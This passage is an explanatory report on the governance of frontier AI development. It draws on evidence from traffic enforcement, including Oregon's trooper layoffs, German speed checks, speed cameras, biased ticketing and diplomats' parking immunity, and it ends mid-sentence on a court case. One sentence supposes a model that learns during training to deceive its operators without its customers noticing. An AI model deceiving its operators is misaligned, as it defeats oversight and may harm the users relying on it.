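# Can AI development be governed? Traffic policing and other models of enforcement

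## What governing AI development requires

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-5, which ran inside ChatGPT, was one when it came out in 2025. These models write software, solve mathematical problems and, with access to a browser or a company's computers, carry out long tasks with little human help. Building one costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so few organisations try. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of such American firms at five to ten.

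Governments have started to write safety rules for AI developers. The European Union has its AI Act, and by August 2026 three American states had passed statutes on frontier AI safety, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Enforcing these rules depends on an oversight body, meaning an institution with the power to inspect developers and to require or seek changes in their conduct. That body must be able to find out what a company is building and act in time.

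### How a company makes a frontier model

A developer first needs computing power, or compute. The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Ordinary computers are far too slow, so developers buy specialised chips or rent them from a cloud provider, and run them together in data centres. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large training run needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working for weeks or months.

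Outsiders can already intervene before training begins, through the supply of computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four features that distinguish compute from the other ingredients of AI: outsiders can detect it, suppliers can refuse to sell it, anyone can count it, and few companies make it. Outsiders can also intervene through cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that these providers keep records of their customers, verify what those customers do, and act against the ones who break the rules.

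The next stage is the training run. Staff collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data, which the model then processes. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model, called weights. Once the run ends, the weights are, for practical purposes, the model itself, and a person can copy this very long list of numbers as a file. A government could demand notice before a large run starts, or send an inspector to check the data centre's records during the run. Physical control is less useful afterwards, because a thief who copies the weights has the model without repeating the training.

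The long first training run, called pre-training, produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then refine the model by training it on chosen examples or by rewarding good answers. They alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Some of the tests check whether the model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon. Outside evaluators could run these tests too, if the company chose to give them access or the law required it to.

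The company can now use the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment, meaning that the system is functioning and useful but only the organisation that built it has access. Internal versions often have fewer safeguards than the ones customers get. Some comply with any request, and some can read the company's code or launch new training runs. Regulators learn only what the company discloses about internal use, because it doesn't produce the user reports, press coverage, independent research and attention from competitors that follow a public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internal deployment as a possible gap in existing law and acknowledges that outsiders know little about its extent.

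In the last step, the company releases the model. It may sell access through a website or a programming interface, which it can withdraw later, or publish the weights for download, which it cannot undo.

AI development means the training, testing and internal use of a model. Under most statutes, deployment begins when the model reaches customers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, similarly defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, but it also imposes some duties on internal use.

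### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have to decide which models a rule covers before anyone knows what those models can do. They usually use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. A 2023 federal order also used 10^26 for its reporting duty, but the next administration revoked the order.

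The tenfold difference between the European and Californian thresholds greatly affects how many models each covers. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reported 2 public models above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 above 10^25. Both thresholds may cover many more models within a few years. The paper's median forecasts for the end of 2028 were 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25.

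Training compute is also a rough proxy for danger, and it has become less accurate. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which gained much of its ability by spending more compute on each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming, though it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might perform like one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more compute when answering. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that current thresholds do not count compute spent after training.

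Even counting the compute is difficult. It can be unclear whether a developer should include work lost when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or compute used to generate artificial training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but in many different ways, and a company near the threshold would have reason to pick the most convenient answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no regime with an independent technical means of checking the training compute that developers report.

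These faults are serious if thresholds are meant to measure danger, but less serious if they are used to decide whom to watch. Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen and back them up with other duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base the rules on the company, covering, for example, any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods and is easier for legislators to follow.

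### Rules on development and rules on use

Many people in the industry would regulate the use of AI but not its development. The investment firm a16z, which has an interest in the outcome, takes this position in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The firm argues that past laws governed the applications people used, not the underlying technical protocols, and that rules on building models would give large companies an advantage over small ones.

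Rules on the use of AI are easier to enforce than rules on its development. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applications has an address, a licence and customers who complain. Development happens in private, and the resulting model can be sent across borders as a file. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accordingly treats rules on use as feasible and already under way, but doubts that any country can restrain development worldwide.

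A rule on frontier development, however, applies to only a few firms, whereas a rule on use may apply to nearly everybody. Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it might have applied to a small business that advertised a vacancy on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A regulator of use therefore has far too many people to watch, despite having plenty of evidence, while a regulator of development has poor evidence about a few companies.

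Some risks can be addressed only by rules on developers. If a model learns during training to deceive the people who operate it, its customers will generally be unable to notice, and they may be the victims. Rules on customers' conduct don't address that risk, or the risks from a model that never leaves the company.

### The five tasks of enforcement

Enforcing any rule involves stating it clearly, detecting breaches, attributing each breach to a violator, imposing a sanction and correcting the conduct. Failure at any one of these tasks can make the others ineffective.

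Unclear wording is already a problem in AI law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper note that the statute does not define "extensively". A company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about what it means.

Detection depends heavily on AI companies. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. This works only if developers look for problems, and a careless rule can discourage them from looking. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if legal duties began when a company found a dangerous property in its model, companies would have a reason to stop searching.

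Attribution can be difficult even when only five to ten firms are under suspicion. One company may train a model, another may modify it and a cloud provider may own the machines, so it may be unclear which of them broke the rule. If the weights have leaked, the person running the model may have no connection to any of the three.

A sanction has to affect someone who wants to avoid it. Even then, punishment may not correct the conduct, because a company can pay a fine and keep the model. To correct the conduct, an authority might need to order the company to retrain the model, restrict its internal use, improve the security around its weights or stop a training run in progress. Each of these orders takes technical knowledge that collecting a fine does not.

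### Deterrence and prevention

Most sanctions are supposed to deter people by making them expect punishment. The standard account of deterrence is the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in another way.

Let *g* be the gain from a violation, *p* the probability of capture and punishment, and *f* the punishment expressed in money. The violator collects *g* and loses *f* with probability *p*, so on average the violation brings in *g* − *pf*. For someone indifferent to risk, deterrence therefore requires:

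*p* × *f* > *g*

The product on the left is the expected penalty. A driver who faces a $200 fine for speeding and a 1 in 100 chance of being caught has an expected penalty of $2. If arriving early is worth $5 to him, he speeds. To deter him, the state must raise the fine above $500 or catch him more than once in every 40 trips.

Raising the fine should cost the state less than catching more offenders, because detection takes police, judges and equipment. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, a state would minimise its losses by catching very few of them and punishing those very severely. But real offenders seem to like taking risks. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, and the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the sentence, as one would expect of such people. Those crimes included robbery and car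 theft, so the estimates may be a poor guide to how companies behave.

The condition also applies to companies, and it is hard to meet. Suppose a developer expects to gain $1 billion by skipping a safeguard and finishing a model sooner, and thinks it has a 1 in 10 chance of being punished. Only a penalty above $10 billion would deter it.

Prevention stops a violation before it happens, through a licence, an inspector on site or a lock on the door. It burdens careful companies along with careless ones, and officials must decide what to forbid before they have seen the harm. Punishment afterwards is usually good enough when violations are small, frequent and reparable.

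Punishment after the fact is not enough when the harm can't be undone, the violator could never pay for it, or the violator doesn't fear punishment. Frontier AI may involve all three. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company just above the statute's revenue threshold takes in about half that amount in a year. If someone steals the weights of a dangerous model, fining the developer doesn't recover the copies.

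Other industries with comparable hazards involve regulators early. Kwon and Casper mention American nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies, which submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. Doing the same for AI is difficult because a model's dangerous properties are hardest to measure during training. A preventive regime would have to act on incomplete evidence or spend much of its early effort gathering better evidence.

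### Selective enforcement

Selective enforcement means pursuing some violators and not others who did the same thing. It has three sources: limited staff, officials' discretion and the immunity of particular violators.

Nearly all law enforcement agencies have limited staff. Becker even asked how many offenders should go unpunished, since each further conviction costs money and eventually costs more than the harm it prevents. An official exercises discretion by warning one person and charging another after catching both, for reasons that may be good or bad. Immunity protects a violator from prosecution however strong the evidence is, as with a diplomat whom local courts cannot try. SB 53 contains a related exemption, since its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

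These sources affect the expected penalty in different ways. If an agency is short of staff and picks its cases at random, *p* falls for everyone. Discretion and immunity can lower *p* for particular violators, who may well know it. For a developer confident of protection, *p* is close to zero, so raising the fine barely changes the expected penalty.

### Three meanings of "achievable"

People who argue about whether AI development can be governed may have different goals in mind. The most modest is to influence developers within one country. SB 53 attempts this by requiring large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Koonin, despite his doubts about wider control, recommends a similar national measure, under which developers would keep detailed internal records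 of capabilities, tests and incidents and open them to a government body in confidence. Such a regime would succeed if a handful of companies behaved differently because of it. Koonin adds that it would not constrain anyone abroad.

Binding all leading developers is a larger task because they answer to different governments. After OpenAI released o1, both Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced its approach in less than a year. An American rule could have stopped OpenAI and Google, but not DeepSeek. Binding them all requires an agreement between states. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies the components of such an agreement: rules, an institution that enforces them and settles disputes, and technical means of verification, which is independent checking that each party does what it has promised.

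The most ambitious goal is to prevent anyone, anywhere, from building a given capability. This requires authorities to find unknown developers as well as ensure that every known one complies. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well controls would work as dangerous capabilities came to need less compute. They judged that the search for hidden facilities would fail first, because a small facility resembles a great many ordinary buildings, and that monitoring known facilities and tracking new chips would remain workable for longer. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out consumer chips, so it may well be too optimistic.

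Two techniques already make it easier to develop advanced AI without a giant facility. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer acquire advanced abilities cheaply, although it cannot by itself advance the frontier. Distributed training spreads the work over several sites, which reduces the need for one enormous data centre. A ban that works while development requires a few giant facilities could therefore fail some years later if a rack of chips in a warehouse is enough, even with no change in the law or in anyone's willingness to enforce it.

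## How speed enforcement changes driving

Traffic police check a small share of journeys, and most drivers who speed on a given day go unpunished. Speeding is still a good offence for studying deterrence, because police record crashes in detail and governments sometimes raise or cut enforcement abruptly.

Comparing heavily and lightly patrolled roads can mislead because police send more patrols to dangerous roads. A heavily patrolled road may have many crashes even if the patrols prevent some. Streetsblog California's *Study* (2021) describes an American analysis that found no significant correlation between police stops per mile and crashes per mile. That result could occur if patrols did nothing, or if they prevented crashes but police sent more of them to the worst roads. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers look for changes in policing that had nothing to do with crashes.

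### The layoff of Oregon's state troopers

In February 2003, Oregon laid off 35 percent of its roadway troopers because it was short of money. Voters had limited property taxes in 1997 and then rejected a measure to raise other revenue. Because the layoff was caused by the budget rather than the crash rate, it was a natural experiment. DeAngelo and Hansen (2014) used it in *Life and Death in the Fast Lane* to estimate how the troopers had affected road safety.

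The study compared Oregon with its neighbours Washington and Idaho, and with a "synthetic" Oregon, a weighted mix of states whose earlier crash record resembled Oregon's. Citations for speeding and reckless driving fell by 25 percent after the layoff, according to *Highway Patrol Traffic Enforcement* (2014), an account of the study on the economics blog Conversable Economist. Both automatic counters and the speeds troopers wrote on tickets showed that drivers sped up.

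Highway deaths also rose, by 12 to 14 percent relative to Washington and Idaho, according to the State of Oregon's *The Effect of Police Enforcement on Roadway Safety*, a summary of the research. In dry weather the increase was 19 to 26 percent, which makes sense if speeding was the cause, since rain slows many drivers regardless of enforcement. Relative to the rest of the United States, the increase was only 5 to 6 percent. The size of the effect therefore depends a good deal on the comparison, though deaths rose in both.

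DeAngelo and Hansen estimated that $309,000 spent on state police would prevent one highway death. American economists commonly treat a safety measure as worthwhile if it costs less than about $9 million per life saved, so by that standard the layoff was a very poor way to save money. DeAngelo and Hansen also calculated that Oregon would have had 2,167 fewer deaths between 1979 and 2005 if it had kept its 1979 staffing (the state's summary gives 2,302). This estimate deserves less confidence than the cost per life saved, because it extrapolates from one layoff to a quarter of a century.

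All of this evidence comes from a single state, and Conversable Economist adds that hiring troopers might save fewer lives than were lost by dismissing them. Publicity may also have played a part. In HeraldNet's *Oregon troopers overwhelmed*, a senior trooper said officers no longer looked twice at a car doing less than 80 miles an hour, which told readers roughly how fast they could drive without being stopped.

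### Germany's one-day speed checks

German police have experimented with sudden increases in enforcement. In February 2012 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia held the first "Blitzmarathon", a day of mass speed checks that police announced in advance, usually with the locations. Other states joined later. On the nationwide day in September 2014, more than 13,000 officers worked at 7,500 sites, according to ETSC's *Enforcement marathon yields increase in German speeders* (2014). They checked over three million drivers and found about 3 percent speeding.

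Bauernschuster and Rekers (2022), in *Speed Limit Enforcement and Road Safety*, studied seven Blitzmarathon days between 2012 and 2014, using police records of 1.5 million accidents by day and county. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compared the change in accidents in places that held a Blitzmarathon with the change in places that did not, after allowing for the season, day of the week, weather and school holidays.

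On Blitzmarathon days, accidents fell by 7.5 percent and slight injuries by 8.5 percent. The estimates for severe injuries (down 9.0 percent) and deaths (down 4.8 percent) were not statistically significant. Germany had about eight road deaths a day in these data, so a few Blitzmarathon days were unlikely to reveal a modest change in deaths. Evidence that enforcement saves lives as well as preventing minor crashes has to come from other sources.

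In the three days after the checks ended, accidents in the participating states were back at their usual level, although newspapers were still covering the campaign. Bavaria twice continued its extra checks for another week, and the reduction there lasted for that week.

The organisers had hoped that the warnings about the dangers of speeding in their publicity would change people's habits for good. Bauernschuster and Rekers tested this on German freeways that have no speed limit, where drivers heard the same warnings but ran no risk of a speeding ticket. Accidents there did not fall. Drivers apparently slowed down to avoid fines and sped up again once the risk had passed.

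There is some evidence of a longer effect. Spiegel Online's *Blitzmarathons offenbar wirkungslos* (2020) cites an RWTH Aachen University study that found average speeds near Cologne were 2 to 3 kilometres an hour lower for a time after a Blitzmarathon. However, the study measured speeds at particular sites, and a slight slowing at a few places would be hard to see in a whole county's accident figures.

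The study is weakest on the nationwide dates, because nearly every state takes part and few places remain for comparison. Something else about those days could have reduced accidents. Bauernschuster and Rekers tried a stricter version that adjusts for each calendar date separately, but it could use only the smaller campaigns in two states. Its estimates were imprecise, though compatible with the main result. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the announcements from that of the officers and devices people saw at the roadside.

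### Certainty and severity

Germany's Blitzmarathon campaigns raised the chance of being caught speeding, or at least drivers' idea of it, without raising fines. In North Rhine-Westphalia, an average driver covering 24 kilometres could expect to pass 1.1 speed checks on a normal day and 2.7 during the campaign. Research on deterrence gives little reason to think that multiplying fines by about two and a half without adding checks would work as well, although the two approaches are equivalent under the expected-penalty formula.

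The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed that research in two 2013 reviews, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and one written for economists. He found much more consistent evidence for the deterrent effect of certain punishment than for that of severe punishment. He noted that nearly all the evidence on certainty concerns the chance of being caught, rather than the chance of being convicted or sentenced once caught. The safest conclusion is that the prospect of being caught deters people more than the harshness of the punishment.

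Nagin explained part of this effect by distinguishing two things police do. They arrest people after a crime, and their presence can also stop someone from committing one, as a guard at a shop door does. A driver who sees a patrol car slows down at once. A larger fine influences him only through his estimate of a remote penalty, and he may not know the amount. Harsher penalties also have diminishing returns, especially in prison sentences, where adding years to an already long term seems to deter few people. Most of the studies Nagin reviewed are about crimes such as burglary and robbery, so they support the traffic evidence but don't replace it.

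Punishment still matters, because drivers would soon stop slowing down for a camera that never led to a fine. Bauernschuster and Rekers cite work by Dusek and Traxler showing that drivers who had been punished for speeding drove more slowly for the next two years, and work by Gehrsitz showing that a temporary licence suspension made reoffending less likely in the following year. Those studies looked at people the police had caught, whereas the Blitzmarathon affected everyone who expected a check.

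The same number of officers can prevent more accidents when drivers can't predict where they will be. In a randomised trial in India, Banerjee and colleagues found that drink-driving checkpoints reduced accidents and deaths when police moved them around. Fixed checkpoints did less, presumably because drivers learned to avoid them.

### Speed cameras and how far they reach

Cameras are the cheapest way to keep the risk of being caught high at one spot. The College of Policing's *Speed cameras* summarises a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that draws on a review of 51 studies. Compared with sites that had no camera:

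| Outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Average speed | 7% |
| Share of vehicles over the limit | 52% |
| All collisions | 19% |
| Collisions causing injury | 18% |
| Severe or fatal collisions | 21% |

These averages are less reliable than they look. The Cochrane review *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* covers 35 studies, in which crashes near cameras fell by 8 to 49 percent. The review did not calculate an average because the studies differed too much, and it concluded that cameras reduce crashes by an amount that is not yet known. The effect is hard to measure partly because authorities tend to install cameras after a year with unusually many crashes, when the number would probably have fallen anyway. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview, graded eleven reviews of traffic enforcement and rated four as moderate quality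 and the other seven lower.

The newest review, *Effectiveness of speed cameras in reducing speed* (Amancio, Cecy Gadda and colleagues, 2026), covers only speed and includes 94 studies from a search that ended in December 2024. About 78 of them measured speeds with and without a camera's influence, and most of the others relied on questionnaires. Amancio and colleagues describe the evidence as fragmented because researchers measured speed in different ways on very different roads. They call for more continuous measurement and more research on the distance over which drivers keep to the limit.

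Speed cameras affect driving over a zone of a few hundred metres to several kilometres, according to *Voronoi-Based Heuristic Algorithms for Speed Camera Location Considering Area-Wide Influence*. Some drivers brake just before the camera and accelerate just after it, which researchers call the "kangaroo jump". A measurement taken beside the camera would therefore overstate how much drivers slowed over the whole trip.

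Average-speed cameras time a car between two points, so a driver gains nothing by braking at the first camera and then speeding to the second. *How effective are speed cameras and average speed checks?*, a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, reports that these systems reduce crashes by 30 percent and serious and fatal crashes by 56 percent. Its figures for ordinary cameras are 19 and 21 percent. The two pairs of figures come from separate meta-analyses and probably from different kinds of road, so the type of camera may not explain the whole difference.

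Permanent cameras can have a lasting effect, which a one-day campaign did not. New York City installed 2,000 cameras between 2014 and 2023, and an evaluation using 700,000 collisions found sustained reductions in crashes, according to *New study provides evidence about New York City's speed camera program*. Drivers adjusted over several months. Streetsblog New York City's *Thursday's Headlines* reports that violations fell by 26.5 percent from the first month after activation to the second, and were 47.7 percent below their initial level by the fifth. Falling ticket numbers were a sign that the cameras worked, so a police force that judged itself by tickets issued would have mistaken the decline for failure.

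Enforcement can also create new dangers. One review in the 2022 overview found that red-light cameras cut right-angle collisions by about 10 percent but raised rear-end collisions by 40 percent. Drivers who brake hard to avoid a ticket may be hit from behind.

### The system behind the officer

A police officer with a radar gun can measure a car's speed, but punishing the driver depends on records and institutions that took decades to build.

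In Germany, mobile radar and laser devices usually record a speeding car's number plate without the driver being stopped, and a letter with the fine arrives a few weeks later. This works because a public register links each plate to an owner. The fine starts at 10 euros and went up to 700 in the years that Bauernschuster and Rekers studied. More serious offences also add penalty points to the driver's personal account, and at a certain number he loses his licence, at least for a time. After repeated speeding the suspension can be indefinite, and he must then pass a medical and psychological test to drive again.

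Number plates let the police find drivers who have already driven away. Licences let the state link a driver's offences over the years, which would otherwise each lead to a separate small fine. The state can also take a licence away, and rich drivers value their licences as much as poor drivers do.

Courts hear disputed tickets and cases too serious for a fine by post. Compulsory insurance helps ensure that victims are compensated, and in many countries insurers charge drivers more after a conviction. The police also need clear legal authority. Bauernschuster and Rekers note that the effect of laws such as bans on texting while driving depends on whether officers may stop a driver for that offence alone.

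Other safety measures work without catching anyone. A speed hump slows every car that crosses it, including those with stolen plates. Seat belts and airbags protect people in the crashes that still happen, and some newer cars can help the driver keep to the limit. Neath and Gordon argue in *We Can't Only Enforce Our Way Out of a Deadly Traffic Crisis* that policy has relied too heavily on police in the United States, where nearly 43,000 people died on the roads in 2021. This is consistent with the Oregon result, because removing troopers can increase deaths even where rebuilding a junction would save more lives than the troopers did.

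### Why catching a few speeders is enough to save lives

Small changes in speed have large effects on safety. Amancio and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures showing that each extra kilometre an hour raises the risk of a crash with injuries by about 3 percent and of a fatal crash by 4 to 5 percent. If drivers slow down by an average of 2 kilometres an hour for fear of a ticket, fatal crashes should fall by about 8 to 10 percent. This could happen even if most of those drivers were still speeding and police had fined almost none of them.

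In 1974, Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel, and drivers across the United States slowed down. People also drove less, which alone would have reduced deaths. But a National Research Council committee, quoted by the insurers' research institute IIHS, credited the limit with 3,000 to 5,000 fewer highway deaths that year.

Drivers also risk a ticket each time they speed, so even a small risk adds up. Suppose a man speeds on 500 trips a year and has a 1 in 100 chance of being caught on each. His chance of getting through the year without a ticket is 0.99^500, or less than 1 percent. He will probably get about five tickets, and if they carry penalty points, he may lose his licence.

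Most speeding trips end safely, so police can miss nearly all of them and still succeed by reducing the total number of crashes. Germany had around 950 police-recorded accidents on an average day during the study, and a nationwide Blitzmarathon reduced that number by roughly 70.

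## Selective enforcement on the road

An officer who sees ten cars speeding can usually stop only one. The officer then decides whether to write a ticket, and in some American states has a good deal of say over the size of the fine. Traffic records are detailed enough for researchers to work out who benefits from these decisions, and speed alone does not determine which drivers are fined.

### Officers who write down a lower speed

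In Florida, driving 10 miles an hour over the limit costs about $75 more than driving 9 over. Officers usually know a car's speed from radar, but they can write a lower one on the ticket. Nearly a third of the state's speeding citations are for exactly 9 miles an hour over the limit.

*A Few Bad Apples* (Goncalves and Mello, 2021) used this spike, which economists call bunching, to measure how lenient individual officers in the Florida Highway Patrol were. The records contain the speed written on the ticket but not the speed measured by radar. So if white drivers got more tickets for 9 mph over the limit, officers might have favoured them, or those drivers might have been driving more slowly.

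In a 2018 draft, Goncalves and Mello explain how they separated racial differences in driving from differences in how officers treated drivers. About a third of officers gave no discounts, and their tickets show no spike at the discounted speed, so they record how fast the ticketed drivers were really going. Because strict and lenient officers stopped similar drivers at a given place and time, any racial gap in the strict officers' tickets had to come from driving, and the officers had to be the source of any additional gap in the lenient officers' tickets.

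In the draft, lenient officers gave the discount to white drivers six percentage points more often than to Black and Hispanic drivers, against a base rate of 45 percent. The published version estimates that 42 percent of officers discriminated. Bias varied widely among officers. In the draft, the most common type of officer treated everyone alike, while an officer at the 90th percentile was nearly twice as likely to give the discount to a white driver as to a Black or Hispanic driver.

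In the draft's simulations, firing the most biased officers narrowed the gap only a little. Minority drivers also tended to drive where officers were stricter with everybody, and moving lenient officers there removed nearly all of the gap. The records leave out stops that ended in a warning, so the study misses the most generous kind of leniency.

### Who gets stopped

A study that starts from tickets can't show whether police stopped the right people. Suppose officers stop white drivers only for flagrant speeding but stop minority drivers for mild speeding as well. If both groups then receive equal fines, the ticket data won't reveal the unequal treatment in the stops.

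In *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using data from the ride-hailing company Lyft, whose drivers carry a phone that transmits their location every 10 seconds, whether or not a police officer is nearby. The researchers matched 222,838 Florida drivers to state records of speeding citations between 2017 and 2020. At the same speed, minority drivers were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a citation, and they paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines.

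The Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) acknowledges that these estimates rest on only about 1,400 citations. Lyft drivers also have a professional reason to avoid tickets, so they may not resemble other motorists. The researchers had self-reported race for the 45.7 percent of drivers who were registered voters, and inferred the race of the rest with a model trained on that group.

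Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the gap to animus because they found no difference between the groups in accidents or repeat offences that might have justified it. The evidence for animus is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because the location data would look the same if officers were sincerely mistaken about which drivers are dangerous.

Police departments can also create racial disparities by patrolling some areas more than others. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, compared driving speeds with police stops in ten large American cities. People spent about as much time speeding in white neighbourhoods as in others, but in several cities the police concentrated on a few small areas. An officer in one of those areas could treat every driver he met alike and still contribute to unequal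 enforcement.

### Out-of-town drivers and local budgets

Town police in Massachusetts answer to local politicians, who need votes and revenue. Drivers from elsewhere can supply revenue but can't vote in the town, and they must make a special trip to contest a ticket. *Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2009) predicted that officers would fine these drivers more often, particularly when a town was short of money and the law prevented it from raising property taxes. Data on traffic stops supported the prediction. The Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Political Economy at Any Speed* reports that both the likelihood and the size of fines rose as property tax revenue fell across 350 municipalities.

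*Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009) also found that tickets increased when local revenue fell, but did not drop significantly when revenue recovered.

Money can't explain the bias in Florida, because the county kept the fines and state troopers gained nothing from them. Enforcement can also be useful even when its motive is bad. In *More Tickets, Fewer Accidents* (2008), Makowsky and Stratmann used budget shortfalls as a natural experiment, much as other researchers used Oregon's layoffs. They found that the extra tickets towns issued to raise money made their roads safer.

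### Diplomats' parking tickets in New York

Some drivers escape penalties even when officers ticket them. Diplomats at the United Nations and their families have immunity from prosecution and lawsuits in the United States. New York police could ticket cars with diplomatic plates, but until late 2002 nobody could make the owners pay. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats accumulated more than 150,000 unpaid tickets and over $18 million in fines. In 43 percent of cases the driver had stopped in a loading zone, typically blocking a driveway or business entrance, and in another 7 percent the driver had parked in front of a fire hydrant.

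*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) treats parking by officials from 149 countries as an experiment. The officials worked in the same few streets, and none faced a penalty for parking illegally. The expected-penalty formula implies that all of them would park wherever they liked. Some came close to doing so, while others left no unpaid tickets.

| Country | Unpaid tickets per diplomat per year, 1997–2002 | The same, 2002–2005 |
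|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| United Kingdom | 0.0 | 0.01 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Diplomats from countries that experts and investors rated as corrupt tended to have more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel estimated that going from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's would reduce violations by about 80 percent. But there were many exceptions. Kuwait had a fairly good rating and the worst record, while Colombia and Ecuador had poor ratings and no unpaid tickets. The simple correlation between a country's rating and its tickets per diplomat was only 0.18.

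Diplomats also collected more unpaid tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was steepest among those from the least corrupt countries, who had started with very few. *Caught in the Act but Not Punished* (Jensenius and Wood, 2016) calls this "constraint decay" and suggests that people learn from their own experience, or from colleagues, that they won't be punished. However, it notes that the vast majority of diplomats had no unpaid tickets.

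Jensenius and Wood also point out that research on deterrence usually assumes that people who are caught will be punished. New York's police constantly caught diplomats and recorded each offence in writing, but the chance of punishment after that was zero, so hiring more traffic wardens or doubling the fine would have achieved nothing.

In the autumn of 2002, the State Department gave New York permission to revoke the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. The city promptly penalized vehicles from 30 countries as a warning to others. Unpaid violations fell by more than 98 percent. Fisman and Miguel's averages imply a drop from about 29,000 a year to fewer than 600.

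Most of the fall in unpaid tickets came from diplomats changing how they parked, rather than from paying their tickets. When Fisman and Miguel counted paid tickets too, their estimate still implied a fall of well over 90 percent. The study has no comparison group of diplomats who were at no risk of losing their plates, but the fall was so sudden and large that another cause is hard to imagine.

In 2002 the American government got the diplomats to comply by threatening to withdraw a privilege that it had granted and that they used every day. No court gained power over them. This shows that officials of foreign states can be made to follow a rule while keeping their legal immunity, as long as the authority enforcing it controls something they want.

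The parking violations are much weaker evidence about whether states themselves will obey rules. The offenders were individuals looking for convenient parking, and no government had an important interest in defending them. They could have complied by paying for a garage or walking farther. They broke the rules on public streets in the enforcing country, where any police officer could see the violations. A government that thinks its security depends on breaking a rule, and can do so in secret on its own territory, is in a very different position. Congress had also let the city ask for unpaid fines, plus 10 percent, to be deducted from the offending country's foreign aid. That penalty would have fallen on governments, but nobody ever imposed it, so its effect is unknown.

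### Proving selective enforcement in court

Researchers can find bias by analyzing thousands of tickets, but a driver who thinks an officer singled him out has to prove it in court. Two 1996 United States Supreme Court decisions make that very difficult.

In *Whren v. United States*, plainclothes drug officers in Washington, D.C., noticed two young Black men in a truck that had waited at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds. The truck then turned without signalling and drove off fast. The officers stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in the passenger's hands. The men argued that the traffic violation was a pretext, since the department's rules generally barred plainclothes officers in unmarked cars from enforcing traffic law. They warned that because nearly everyone breaks some traffic rule, police could stop anyone they liked.

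The Court unanimously ruled against them. A stop is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, if the officer has probable cause to believe that the driver broke a traffic law. The officer's real motive doesn't matter. A driver who alleges racial discrimination must rely instead on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

*United States v. Armstrong* sets out what a claim of selective prosecution requires. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles had charged several Black men with dealing crack. The defendants said prosecutors had chosen them because of their race, and asked for the government's records on how it selected cases. Their main evidence was a list of all 24 comparable cases that the public defender's office had closed in 1991. The defendant was Black in every case.

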